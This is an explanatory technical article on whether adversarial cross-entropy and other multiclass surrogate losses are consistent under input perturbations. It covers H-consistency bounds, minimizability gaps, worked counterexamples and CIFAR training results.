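# Consistency of adversarial cross-entropy and other multiclass surrogate losses

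## What does it mean for a multiclass loss to be consistent under attack?

A surrogate loss is a function that a training algorithm minimises in place of the error rate, which is too hard to minimise. A surrogate is consistent if driving its average value to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. For ordinary classification, statisticians worked out much of the theory between 2004 and 2007. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for neural networks, is consistent in this setting, as are many other losses.

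Adversarial examples reopened the question of consistency. These are inputs that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but that a network misclassifies. A classifier that has to withstand such changes is judged by a stricter error rate, and the usual way to train one is to minimise cross-entropy at the worst input within the attacker's reach. Consistency in the ordinary setting does not establish that this procedure is consistent, and the stricter setting needs its own definitions.

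### The robust error

A multiclass classifier h takes an input x, say an image, and gives each label y a score h(x, y). Its prediction is the label with the highest score. The margin of a label is its lead over the best rival:

margin(x, y) = h(x, y) − max { h(x, y′) : y′ ≠ y }

The margin of the true label is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the true label ties with another label for the highest score.

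The adversary may replace x by any point x′ in the perturbation ball around x, which is the set of points with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ. Here γ is the perturbation radius and ‖·‖ is a fixed norm. In experiments on small photographs, the norm is often the largest change to any pixel value, and a common choice of γ is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale. The adversarial zero-one loss at a labelled example (x, y) is 1 if the margin of y is zero or negative somewhere in the ball, and 0 otherwise. The risk of a loss is its average over the data distribution, and the risk of the adversarial zero-one loss is called the robust error.

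That definition, which follows Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, counts a tie as an error, and this convention can change results. Under it, a classifier that gives every label a score of zero at every input has a robust error of 1. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, instead break ties in favour of the highest-numbered label. The same classifier then predicts that label everywhere, so no perturbation can change its prediction, and it errs only on examples of the other labels. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, object that counting ties as errors departs from the loss in the founding papers on consistency and may lead to inaccurate results. They write about two classes, but the all-zero classifier shows that the choice matters for any number of classes.

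### Training on the worst nearby point

Minimising the robust error directly is NP-hard for most sets of classifiers, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, point out. Hence the surrogate. The common recipe takes a loss ℓ that works without an adversary and replaces it by its largest value over the ball:

ℓ̃(h, x, y) = sup { ℓ(h, x′, y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ }

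This is the supremum-based version of ℓ. For cross-entropy with softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, the recipe yields adversarial cross-entropy:

sup { −log [ exp h(x′, y) / Σ exp h(x′, j) ] : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ }, with the sum running over all labels j.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this objective at the centre of adversarial training. They wrote the task as a minimum over a maximum,

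min over θ of E [ max over δ in 𝒮 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, 𝒮 for the set of allowed perturbations, and L for a loss such as cross-entropy. Their training loop approximates the inner maximum by projected gradient descent. Starting from a random point in the ball, the algorithm nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The outer loop then updates the network on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. The theory of consistency idealises all of this: it assumes the exact supremum and the true data distribution.

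Mądry and colleagues observe that if the loss is small at every point of the ball, no allowed attack succeeds. Whenever the true label does not have the strictly highest score, its softmax probability is at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. The robust error is therefore at most the adversarial cross-entropy risk divided by log 2, and if that risk can go to zero, so can the robust error.

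In practice the risk stays well above zero. The best CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 paper classified 46% of test images correctly under the strongest attacks, so its average adversarial cross-entropy over the test set was at least 0.37. When even the lowest achievable risk is about that large, the inequality is of little use. It then matters whether the classifiers that come close to the minimum risk also have the lowest achievable robust error.

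The term "adversarial surrogate loss" has a different meaning in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018), where the adversary chooses the distribution of labels and leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Four families of multiclass losses

With two classes, one number (the margin) describes how the classifier treats an example. With more classes, the correct class must be compared with several others, and there is more than one sensible way to combine those comparisons. Research on adversarial consistency mainly uses four families of losses. Three of them use an auxiliary function Φ that never increases as its argument grows, so a bigger lead for the correct class never increases the loss. Common choices are the hinge function, Φ(t) = max{0, 1 − t}, its square, and the exponential e^(−t), all of which are convex. The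 proved bounds under attack rely on the ρ-margin function, which is not convex.

- A max loss applies Φ to the margin alone: Φ(margin(x, y)). Crammer and Singer's multiclass support vector machine uses the hinge version.
- A sum loss adds up a penalty for every rival: Σ Φ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)), over all y′ ≠ y. Weston and Watkins introduced the hinge version.
- A constrained loss, after Lee, Lin and Wahba, ignores the true label's own score and penalises the rivals for scoring high: Σ Φ(−h(x, y′)), over all y′ ≠ y, on condition that the scores at each input add up to zero.
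- A comp-sum loss puts a sum of this kind inside a second function: Φ₁( Σ Φ₂(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) ), where Φ₂ is non-increasing and Φ₁ is non-decreasing and, in the cases of interest, concave. With Φ₂(u) = e^(−u) and Φ₁(u) = log(1 + u) it is exactly softmax cross-entropy, one member of a range that a parameter τ indexes.

The families also differ in how easy they are to use in training. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) bases its training method on sum losses because max losses are not differentiable and the zero-sum condition of constrained losses conflicts with the usual softmax output.

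A small example shows how the four losses behave. Suppose the true label of an image x is "cat" and the other labels are "dog" and "fox". The scores for cat, dog and fox are (0.4, 0.1, −0.5) at x, (0.1, 0.3, −0.4) at a perturbed point u inside the ball, and (0.04, −0.02, −0.02) at another such point v. The scores at each point sum to zero, so the constrained loss applies. The table uses the hinge function for the max, sum and constrained losses, and cross-entropy for the comp-sum loss.

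| Quantity | At x | At u | At v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of "cat" | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Max loss | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Sum loss | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| Constrained loss | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

At x, for instance, cat's score is 0.3 above dog's and 0.9 above fox's, so the sum loss is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−0.3) + e^(−0.9)) = 0.76. Moving from x to u turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, and all four losses rise.

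In the column for v, the network is still barely right, yet the sum loss, the constrained loss and cross-entropy are all higher than at u, where it is wrong. If the ball contained only these three points, an attack that maximised cross-entropy would select v and miss the error at u. The max loss avoids this problem because it is a non-increasing function of the margin, so it reaches its largest value over the ball where the margin is smallest. With two classes, the other families are also functions of the margin, so the discrepancy cannot arise.

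### Consistency, and bounds that put numbers on it

Write T(h) for the robust error of a classifier h and S(h) for its surrogate risk. Let H be the set of classifiers that training may choose from, such as all the functions that one network architecture can represent, and let T⋆ and S⋆ be the lowest values (strictly, the infima) of the two risks over H. The surrogate is H-consistent if, for every data distribution and every sequence h₁, h₂, … of classifiers in H,

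S(hₙ) → S⋆ implies T(hₙ) → T⋆.

If H contains all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means every function anyone could write down, the property is Bayes-consistency.

This definition covers every data distribution, so a loss that fails on even one is inconsistent. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) instead defines consistency for one distribution at a time, which allows a loss to be inconsistent in general but still consistent for particular distributions.

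The choice of H matters as well, because a consistency guarantee over all measurable functions may not hold when training can reach only some of them. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) recounts a 2012 result showing that the classifier that minimises a convex surrogate within a set can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one, even though another classifier in the same set has an error rate arbitrarily close to zero. The paper also warns that consistency concerns limits, so even when a surrogate is consistent, the one of two given classifiers with the smaller surrogate risk may make more mistakes.

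An H-consistency bound is a stronger kind of guarantee, because it covers every classifier in H and not just the end of a sequence. In its simplest form it is an inequality

T(h) − T⋆ ≤ f( S(h) − S⋆ ) for all h in H,

where f is a non-decreasing function. If f(t) = √t, for example, a classifier whose surrogate risk is within 0.01 of the best has a robust error within 0.1 of the best. If f(0) = 0 and f is continuous at zero, H-consistency follows. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) uses the name "surrogate risk bound" for inequalities of this type, and remarks that the adversarial setting has fewer results on them than the ordinary one. Many of the bounds in the literature have a more complicated form than the one above, with an extra term for each of the two losses. Those terms come from the way the proofs work.

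### One input at a time

Proofs of consistency for ordinary classification usually look at a single input. Fix x, and let p(y | x) be the probability that x carries the label y. Averaging the surrogate loss over the labels gives its conditional risk at x,

s(h, x) = Σ p(y | x) ℓ(h, x, y),

and the same average for the zero-one loss gives t(h, x). Let s⋆(x) and t⋆(x) be the lowest values that classifiers in H can reach at that one input. A surrogate is calibrated if a classifier that gets s(h, x) close enough to s⋆(x) also gets t(h, x) as close as one likes to t⋆(x), at every input and for all label probabilities. Calibration is consistency checked one input at a time.

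Meunier and colleagues explain why the pointwise check suffices without an adversary. The ordinary loss at x depends only on the scores at x, so if we can use any measurable function, we can choose the best scores for each input separately. The lowest possible average loss is then the average of the lowest possible losses at each input, and a problem about whole distributions reduces to one about a few numbers at each input. The check is especially simple for two classes, where a convex loss that is differentiable at zero is consistent exactly when its slope there is negative.

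The argument fails when there is an adversary, because the loss at x then depends on the scores throughout the ball around x, and the balls of neighbouring inputs can overlap. Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line and γ = 1. Half the data is at 0 and labelled "cat", and the other half is at 1.5 and labelled "dog". The ball around 0 runs from −1 to 1 and the ball around 1.5 runs from 0.5 to 2.5, so they overlap between 0.5 and 1. A classifier that predicts "cat" throughout the first ball has zero robust error at 0, and one that predicts "dog" throughout the second has zero robust error at 1.5, but no classifier can do both. Whatever it predicts at 0.7, the adversary can move one of the two inputs there and cause a mistake. The lowest possible robust error is therefore one half, which a classifier that always predicts "cat" attains.

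The problem in this example comes entirely from the overlap between balls, so it can't be seen by looking at a single input. Meunier and colleagues prove for two classes that the lowest conditional value of a continuous margin-based loss is the same with or without the adversary, because a classifier can keep its score constant over one ball without increasing the loss.

The minimizability gap measures it. For the surrogate it is

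gap(S) = S⋆ − E[ s⋆(x) ],

the lowest risk that a single classifier can achieve, minus the average of the lowest values achievable at each input separately. The definition of gap(T) is the same with T and t in place of S and s. A gap is never negative. As Mao and colleagues note, it is zero over all measurable functions when the loss depends only on the scores at x, which is the ordinary case. In the example on the line, the gap of the adversarial zero-one loss is ½ − 0 = ½. For adversarial cross-entropy the two inputs compete for probability at the shared points: the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" there add up to at most one, so the average loss cannot fall below log 2, although each input on its own could have a loss as close to zero as one likes. The gap is log 2.

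According to a formula that Zhong gives for two classes, the gap for the adversarial zero-one loss over all measurable functions equals the lowest robust error minus the lowest ordinary error. It is therefore the unavoidable increase in error from requiring robustness for a given distribution. The gap is generally positive, depends on the distribution and on H, and cannot be reduced by training.

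The gaps enter the bounds through a short calculation. Suppose that at every input the two conditional risks satisfy

t(h, x) − t⋆(x) ≤ Γ( s(h, x) − s⋆(x) )

for some concave function Γ. Now average both sides over x. Because Γ is concave, Jensen's inequality allows the average to move inside it. The average of t(h, x) − t⋆(x) is T(h) − T⋆ + gap(T), by the definition of the gap, and the surrogate side works the same way. The result is the general form in Zhong's thesis, apart from a small tolerance term:

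T(h) − T⋆ ≤ Γ( S(h) − S⋆ + gap(S) ) − gap(T).

When both gaps are zero and Γ(0) = 0, this is a simple H-consistency bound, and consistency follows if Γ is continuous at zero. When the gaps are positive, perfect training reduces S(h) to S⋆, but the right-hand side is then Γ(gap(S)) − gap(T), which may not be zero.

So calibration is still necessary for consistency under attack, but it is no longer sufficient. In a 2020 paper at the learning-theory conference COLT, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama studied two-class linear classifiers under attack, identified surrogates that are calibrated for them, and concluded that these surrogates are consistent. Awasthi and colleagues showed in their 2021 paper that this conclusion is false, although the calibration results stand, up to small differences of definition.

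## What does cross-entropy guarantee when inputs are not perturbed?

Tong Zhang proved in 2004 that cross-entropy is consistent in ordinary classification, but consistency does not establish how small the excess loss must be before the error rate is close to its best value. Mao and colleagues answered this question in 2023 with an H-consistency bound for a range of comp-sum losses, including cross-entropy. Without an adversary, T(h) is the ordinary error rate of h, S(h) is its average surrogate loss at the original inputs, and a tie goes to the highest-numbered label.

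### From sum-exponential to mean absolute error

In these losses the inner sum for a true label y is u = Σ exp(h(x, y′) − h(x, y)), over the rival labels y′. The outer function is Φ^τ, with τ ≥ 0:

Φ^τ(u) = [ (1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1 ] / (1 − τ) for τ ≠ 1, and Φ^τ(u) = log(1 + u) for τ = 1.

Since 1 + u is the reciprocal of the softmax probability of the true label, each of these losses is a function of that probability alone. Writing π for it:

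| τ | Name | Loss | π = 0.9 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum-exponential | 1/π − 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 99 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | −log π | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| 1.5 | Generalized cross-entropy | 2(1 − √π) | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.80 |
| 2 | Mean absolute error | 1 − π | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Every τ strictly between 1 and 2 gives a generalized cross-entropy, with the formula (1 − π^(τ−1)) / (τ − 1).

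The losses are nearly equal on examples that the network classifies correctly with confidence, but they differ on examples it gets badly wrong. With τ = 0, one confidently misclassified image can outweigh hundreds of others in the average. With τ above 1, the loss of a single example never exceeds 1/(τ − 1), which limits the effect of a wrong label in the training data. However, the loss is convex in the scores for τ between 0 and 1 but not for larger τ.

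### The bound for cross-entropy

The theorem requires H to be symmetric and complete. Symmetric means that the score functions of all labels come from one common set, with a free choice for each label. Complete means that at every input, the score of a label can take any real value. For every such H, every h in H and every data distribution, Mao and colleagues prove the general bound of the previous section with a specific function Γ_τ:

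T(h) − T⋆ ≤ Γ_τ( S(h) − S⋆ + gap(S) ) − gap(T).

For cross-entropy, Γ₁ is the inverse of the function

𝒯(β) = ½(1 + β) log(1 + β) + ½(1 − β) log(1 − β), for β between 0 and 1.

This function is at least β²/2, so Γ₁(t) is at most √(2t). Both gaps vanish when H contains all measurable functions, or when the best classifiers in H do as well as the best of all measurable functions. The bound then becomes

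T(h) − T⋆ ≤ √( 2 (S(h) − S⋆) ).

Suppose training brings the average cross-entropy to within 0.02 of its minimum. The error rate is then within √0.04 = 0.2 of its minimum. If the best achievable error is 5%, this guarantees only that the error is at most 25%, which is weak for a loss so close to optimal. To guarantee an error within one percentage point of the best, the excess loss must be at most 0.00005.

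### Why a square root

The proof works at one input x. Let a be the label that h predicts, with true probability q given x, and let b be the most probable label, with true probability p given x. If a = b, h makes no avoidable error at x. Otherwise its excess error there is β = p − q, and we must show that its excess loss cannot be too small.

Mao and colleagues compare h with classifiers that differ from it only in two scores at x:

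new score of a = log( exp h(x, b) + μ ), new score of b = log( exp h(x, a) − μ ).

At μ = 0 the two labels swap scores, and other values of μ shift weight between them. The sum of the exponentials over all labels does not change, so every other label keeps its softmax probability, and a and b only divide their joint share differently. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when they divide it in the ratio q to p. But h scores a at least as high as b, so the closest it can come to that ratio is an even split. An even split costs

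p log( 2p/(p + q) ) + q log( 2q/(p + q) )

more than the ideal one. For a given β, this cost is smallest when a and b are the only possible labels, so that p + q = 1, and it then equals 𝒯(β). The excess loss at x is therefore at least 𝒯 of the excess error at x. Averaging over inputs with Jensen's inequality gives the theorem. The argument changes the scores at x and leaves all other inputs alone, a freedom that disappears under attack.

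The worst case in this proof can occur. Suppose the data consist of one input, with label 1 in 60% of cases and label 2 in 40%, and h gives both labels the same score. The tie is resolved in favor of label 2, so the error rate is 0.6, while the lowest possible is 0.4. The cross-entropy is log 2 = 0.6931, and its minimum is 0.6730. The excess loss is therefore 0.0201 and the excess error is 0.2, almost exactly the figures above. With more than two labels, the scores of the others must tend to minus infinity. Mao and colleagues prove that the bound is tight for every τ from 0 to 1, meaning that no better Γ_τ can hold for all distributions. For a particular distribution, the excess error may be far smaller than the bound.

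The square root comes from the curvature of the loss. If two labels have tied scores but their probabilities differ by β, opening a score difference d in favour of the more probable label lowers the expected loss by an amount proportional to βd, but curvature adds back an amount proportional to d². The best d is proportional to β, so the net reduction is only proportional to β². Zhong shows that smooth comp-sum and constrained losses generally have this square-root rate near zero. The hinge function is straight around zero, so d can grow to a fixed size and the reduction is proportional to β, which makes a linear bound possible. More recent work achieves linear bounds with smooth losses. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025) uses a construction called convolutional Fenchel–Young losses, and *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) uses sum losses with a convex,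 continuously differentiable Φ.

### The number of classes

For cross-entropy (τ = 1), the joint softmax share m of a and b cancels out of the calculation. For other values of τ, the reduction in loss from a better split between a and b is multiplied by m^(τ−1). A small m increases this reduction if τ is below 1 and shrinks it if τ is above 1. Since m is only 2/n when all n labels tie, the bounds for τ above 1 depend on the number of classes.

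The table gives the simplified bounds of Mao and colleagues for vanishing gaps, with t for the excess loss.

| τ | Bound on excess error | t = 0.02, 10 classes | t = 0.02, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √(2t) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | √(2.12t) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | √(2t) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | √(2t√n) | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 2 | nt | 0.20 | 2.00 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last entry is uninformative. But the linear bound for mean absolute error is tighter than the square-root bound when t is below 2/n², which is 0.02 for ten classes and 0.0002 for a hundred. The comparison is rough, since an excess of 0.02 may be harder to reach for one loss than for another.

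The tightness theorem only covers τ up to 1, which excludes mean absolute error, but the factor n in the bound for that loss is still necessary. Suppose nine of ten labels each have probability 0.101 and the tenth has 0.091. If all scores are equal and the tenth label wins the tie, the excess error is 0.01. The loss is 0.9 and its lowest possible value is 0.899, so the excess loss is 0.001, exactly a tenth of the excess error.

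### Constrained, sum and max losses

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds*, had already treated the other three families. Their results for constrained losses also assume a symmetric and complete H, and the proof follows the same plan: change only the scores of the predicted and the most probable label, this time keeping the total at zero. Zhong's thesis repeats these bounds in one chapter and derives new ones, by a more general method, in another. With t now standing for S(h) − S⋆ + gap(S), the excess error plus gap(T) is at most:

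| Function Φ in the constrained loss | 2022 bound | Later bound in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | t | t |
| Squared hinge | √t | √(2t) |
| Exponential | √(2t) | √(4t − t²) |
| ρ-margin | t | not treated |

Zhong presents the later bounds as tighter, but those for the squared hinge and the exponential have to be weaker, because the 2022 constants for these losses fail when there are more than two classes. Suppose an input has four labels with probabilities 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and a classifier gives them all a score of zero. The tie is broken in favor of the last label, so the excess error is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2. The squared-hinge loss is 3 and its minimum is 2.973, so the 2022 bound would limit the excess error to √0.027 = 0.16. The exponential loss is also 3, with a minimum of 2.987, and its 2022 bound is also 0.16. The later bounds are both 0.23, which is consistent with the actual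 excess error of 0.2.

The error is easy to locate for the squared hinge. When all scores are zero, the best adjustment of the two scores reduces the loss by β²/(2 − p − q). With two classes, p + q = 1 and the reduction is β², but with more classes it can be nearly as small as β²/2. The square-root form of the guarantee still holds with a larger constant. The thesis's bound for the constrained exponential loss with scores limited in size also uses the two-class constant, so the same example contradicts it when scores are limited to between −1 and 1.

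For sum losses, Awasthi and colleagues prove square-root bounds with the squared hinge and the exponential, and a linear bound with the ρ-margin function. The ordinary hinge gives no such guarantee. If three labels have probabilities 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17, the sum-hinge loss is lowest at scores of 1, 1 and 0. The first two labels tie and the tie goes to the second, so the error rate is 0.65 instead of 0.52 even though the loss is at its minimum.

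Max losses do even worse, because with more than two classes no convex Φ gives a useful bound over all distributions. Any function f that satisfies the inequality must be at least ½ everywhere, even when the excess loss is zero. The ρ-margin function again gives a linear bound. Any non-increasing Φ that tends to zero also gives a linear bound if some classifier in H labels every example correctly.

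### What completeness assumes

Completeness is a weak condition. A linear model is complete if each label has an unbounded bias term, because the bias alone can move the score at any given input to any value. Even a model that ignores its input and gives each label a constant score is symmetric and complete. The theorem also applies to that model, but the gaps then include all the error from its failure to fit the data.

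Suppose there are two equally common labels and the input always determines which one is right. The best constant scores are equal, with a cross-entropy of log 2 and an error rate of ½. If scores could be chosen separately for each input, both losses could be made arbitrarily close to zero, so gap(S) = log 2 and gap(T) = ½. After perfect training, the bound on excess error is Γ₁(log 2) − ½ = 1 − ½ = ½, but the true excess error is zero because every constant classifier has the same error rate.

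There is also a limit to how much a bound of this kind depends on H. A symmetric and complete H can produce any list of scores at a single input, so the lowest conditional risks s⋆(x) and t⋆(x) are the same as for all measurable functions. The terms S⋆ and T⋆ cancel against the gaps, and the theorem reduces to

T(h) − T_all ≤ Γ_τ( S(h) − S_all ),

where T_all and S_all are the lowest risks over all measurable functions. This is a bound on the excess over the best possible classifier, and H plays no part in it beyond containing h. Only when the gaps vanish does it become a statement about the best classifier in H.

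Completeness also causes trouble with finite samples. Mao and colleagues derive a bound for the classifier that minimises the average loss on m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess error is at most

Γ_τ( gap(S) + 4R + 2B √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ) ) − gap(T),

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the losses of classifiers in H can fit random noise, and B is an upper limit on the loss. But if scores can take any value, cross-entropy has no upper limit. B is then infinite, and the bound is empty for cross-entropy under the very assumption that the theorem makes.

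Zhong's thesis removes the assumption by letting scores range only over an interval from −Λ(x) to Λ(x). For a linear model whose weight vectors have norm at most W and whose biases are at most B₀ in size, Λ(x) = W‖x‖ + B₀. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, makes limits of this kind realistic. Let Λ be the smallest value of Λ(x) over all inputs. Softmax probabilities can then always reach

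s_min = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(2Λ)) and s_max = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−2Λ)).

The simplified bound for cross-entropy is √(2t) when t ≤ r²/2 and 2t/r when t > r²/2, where r = (s_max − s_min)/(s_max + s_min).

For most purposes the change is small. With ten classes and scores between −1 and 1, the square root applies up to t = 0.44. If scores are limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, it applies only up to t = 0.016, and the linear part has a slope of about 11. Such a model can barely score any label above the others, so a small excess loss may come with a large excess error.

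Zhong uses this result to criticise a 2023 bound by Zheng and colleagues for cross-entropy with linear models. That bound is not tight, and it holds only for some distributions and some values of the excess loss. Zhong's main objection is that under the bound's assumption on the distribution, the gaps equal the full difference between the best linear model and the best measurable function, so the bound reduces to one that does not depend on the set of linear models. The objection is correct, but by the calculation above it applies equally to the bound for complete sets that Zhong co-authored with Mao and colleagues, although that bound holds for every distribution. A bound depends on H in the way Zhong asks for only when scores are limited.

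### Comparing the losses on images

Mao and colleagues also trained networks with five values of τ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They trained ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image network, for 200 epochs. For each loss, they tried initial learning rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and reported the best model. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly without any attack, as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

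| τ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.37 ± 0.57 | 57.87 ± 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 90.28 ± 0.10 | 65.52 ± 0.34 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 92.59 ± 0.10 | 70.93 ± 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 92.03 ± 0.08 | 69.87 ± 0.39 |
| 2 | 90.35 ± 0.24 | 8.99 ± 0.98 |

Cross-entropy had the highest accuracy on both datasets, and the loss with τ = 1.5 was close behind. Accuracy with mean absolute error was about two percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and collapsed on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would score 1%.

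Mao and colleagues explain the ranking by two opposing effects. They attribute the differences among the losses with τ = 0, 0.5 and 1 to the minimizability gap, since the bounds for these losses have almost the same square-root form. When the input determines the label, their upper limit on the gap falls as τ grows. For example, if the lowest sum-exponential risk is 1 and scores can be large, the limit is 1 for τ = 0, 0.69 for τ = 1 and 0.5 for τ = 2. Beyond τ = 1, however, the bound depends more strongly on the number of classes as τ grows, which loosens it.

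The results fit this account, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The theory ranks upper bounds on the gaps, not the gaps themselves. Also, because one effect favours large τ and the other favours small τ, a peak almost anywhere in the range would have fitted the account.

Mao and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation for the collapse at τ = 2, which is that mean absolute error is hard to optimise. The slope of the loss with respect to the true label's score has size (1 − π)π^(τ−1). An untrained network with 100 classes gives the true label a probability of about 0.01, so the slope is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only 0.0099 for mean absolute error. Training with mean absolute error therefore starts with a signal a hundred times weaker, and the signal is weakest on the examples that the network gets most wrong. With ten classes the initial difference is only tenfold, which is consistent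 with the much smaller loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. H-consistency bounds take the excess loss as given, so they do not account for this difficulty.

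## Why is adversarial cross-entropy not consistent in general?

On some distributions, a classifier can have adversarial cross-entropy arbitrarily close to the minimum and still have a robust error of 1, twice the lowest achievable value. This cannot happen without an adversary, because a classifier with nearly minimal cross-entropy then also has a nearly minimal error rate.

### Two classes on one ball

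The best-known counterexample has two labels, "cat" and "dog". The inputs are uniformly distributed on a ball of radius γ around the origin, and each is equally likely to have either label. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* credits the example to Meunier and colleagues.

The input carries no information about the label, so every classifier errs at least half the time, with or without an adversary. A classifier that always predicts "cat" has a robust error of exactly ½, so T⋆ = ½.

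For the surrogate, let π be the softmax probability of "cat" at x. Even if the adversary leaves x alone, the expected cross-entropy there is

−½ log π − ½ log(1 − π) ≥ log 2,

with equality at π = ½. A classifier that gives both labels a score of zero everywhere has a loss of log 2 at every point, and no perturbation can raise it. Hence S⋆ = log 2.

A linear classifier with its decision boundary through the centre of the ball can give "cat" the score s(w·x) and "dog" the score 0, where s > 0 is the slope and w is scaled so that moving x by γ changes w·x by at most γ. If the true label is "cat", the adversary moves x against w and reduces the margin of "cat" to s(w·x − γ). If the true label is "dog", the adversary moves x the other way and reduces the margin of "dog" to −s(w·x + γ). Both margins are negative for every x in the ball except where w·x = ±γ, which has probability zero. The robust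 error is therefore 1 for every positive slope, however small.

The corresponding losses are log(1 + e^(s(γ − w·x))) for a cat and log(1 + e^(s(γ + w·x))) for a dog. Neither exceeds log(1 + e^(2sγ)), which tends to log 2 as s goes to zero. So the surrogate risk converges to its minimum while the robust error stays at 1.

In one dimension with γ = 1, the figures are:

| Classifier | Adversarial cross-entropy | Robust error |
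|---|---|---|
| Linear, slope 1 | 1.346 | 1 |
| Linear, slope 0.1 | 0.745 | 1 |
| Linear, slope 0.01 | 0.698 | 1 |
| Always "cat", by a margin of 1 | 0.813 | ½ |
| Always "cat", by a margin of 0.1 | 0.694 | ½ |
| Lowest possible | 0.693 | ½ |

The linear classifier with slope 0.1 has a lower adversarial cross-entropy than the constant classifier with a margin of 1, but twice its robust error. The adversarial cross-entropy of the constant classifiers also approaches log 2 as their margin shrinks, so training on this distribution won't necessarily lead to the higher robust error. But since both sequences of classifiers approach the same loss, minimizing adversarial cross-entropy doesn't guarantee the lower robust error either.

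The published versions of the example use a less natural sequence of functions. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) uses a ball of radius γ/2, in which the adversary can move any input to any other, and a score of 1/n at the origin and −1/n everywhere else. No ordinary network computes a function with a spike at a single point, but the linear version shows that the failure does not depend on such functions.

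### Ties are not to blame

If ties count as errors, there is a quicker counterexample, but it works even without an adversary. Put all the data at one input, with either label equally likely. The all-zero classifier then minimises every convex loss of the margin, but its error is 1 because it always ties, while the best possible error is ½. No convex loss of the margin would therefore be consistent, although cross-entropy and many others are consistent under the usual definition. Meunier and colleagues objected to the convention because of this inaccuracy.

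The linear classifiers above avoid the problem. Their margins under attack are strictly negative for both labels, so their robust error is 1 under any rule for ties.

Frank and Niles-Weed count a zero score as a prediction of one fixed label. Under that rule, the all-zero classifier has a robust error of ½ on the shared ball, so it minimises both the surrogate risk and the robust error. The inconsistency therefore appears only in sequences that approach the minimum surrogate risk, not in exact minimisers. This cannot happen in ordinary classification, where Frank and Niles-Weed show that a loss is consistent exactly when all its exact minimisers, with infinite scores allowed, also minimise the error rate.

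### Why small scores cause trouble

When two labels are equally likely, a convex loss is lowest at a score difference of zero. Near zero, a classifier can favour "cat" at one point and "dog" at a neighbouring point for almost no extra loss. This is harmless in ordinary classification, because both predictions are equally likely to be right. Under attack, however, a prediction that changes within the ball is wrong for both labels. The robust error at such inputs therefore depends only on whether the classifier predicts a single label throughout the ball, which has almost no effect on the cross-entropy.

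On the shared ball, both minimizability gaps are zero, since the lowest conditional risks at each input are also log 2 and ½. The inconsistency here therefore does not come from the overlap between balls that made these gaps positive in the first section. With both gaps zero, a bound of the general form would reduce to T(h) − T⋆ ≤ Γ(S(h) − S⋆), and the linear classifiers show that no Γ with a limit of zero at zero can satisfy it.

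Meunier and colleagues need only one input to prove that no convex function of the margin is calibrated under attack. Both labels are equally likely at that input, and the proof uses a classifier whose score spikes there. Because calibration is necessary for consistency, no such loss is consistent either.

### Any number of classes

A short, elementary argument extends the example to n classes. This extension is not a published theorem, and the published negative theorem discussed below covers only two classes.

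Keep the shared ball and the two equally likely labels, and give the other n − 2 labels probability zero. Let the linear classifier give each of those labels the score −M. For an image of a cat, the loss at a perturbed point x′ is

log( 1 + e^(−s(w·x′)) + (n − 2) e^(−M − s(w·x′)) ).

Since w·x′ is at least −2γ, the loss is at most log(1 + e^(2sγ) + (n − 2)e^(−M + 2sγ)). The same bound holds for a dog. As s goes to zero and M goes to infinity, the adversarial cross-entropy falls to log 2. No classifier can do better, because the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" sum to at most one. Whichever label is true, the adversary can still make the other score higher, so the robust error remains 1, while a classifier that always predicts "cat" has a robust error of ½. Adversarial cross-entropy is therefore inconsistent for every number of classes.

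This does not require extremely low scores for the unused labels. With ten classes, M = 10 and sγ = 0.01, these labels add less than 0.0002 to the loss.

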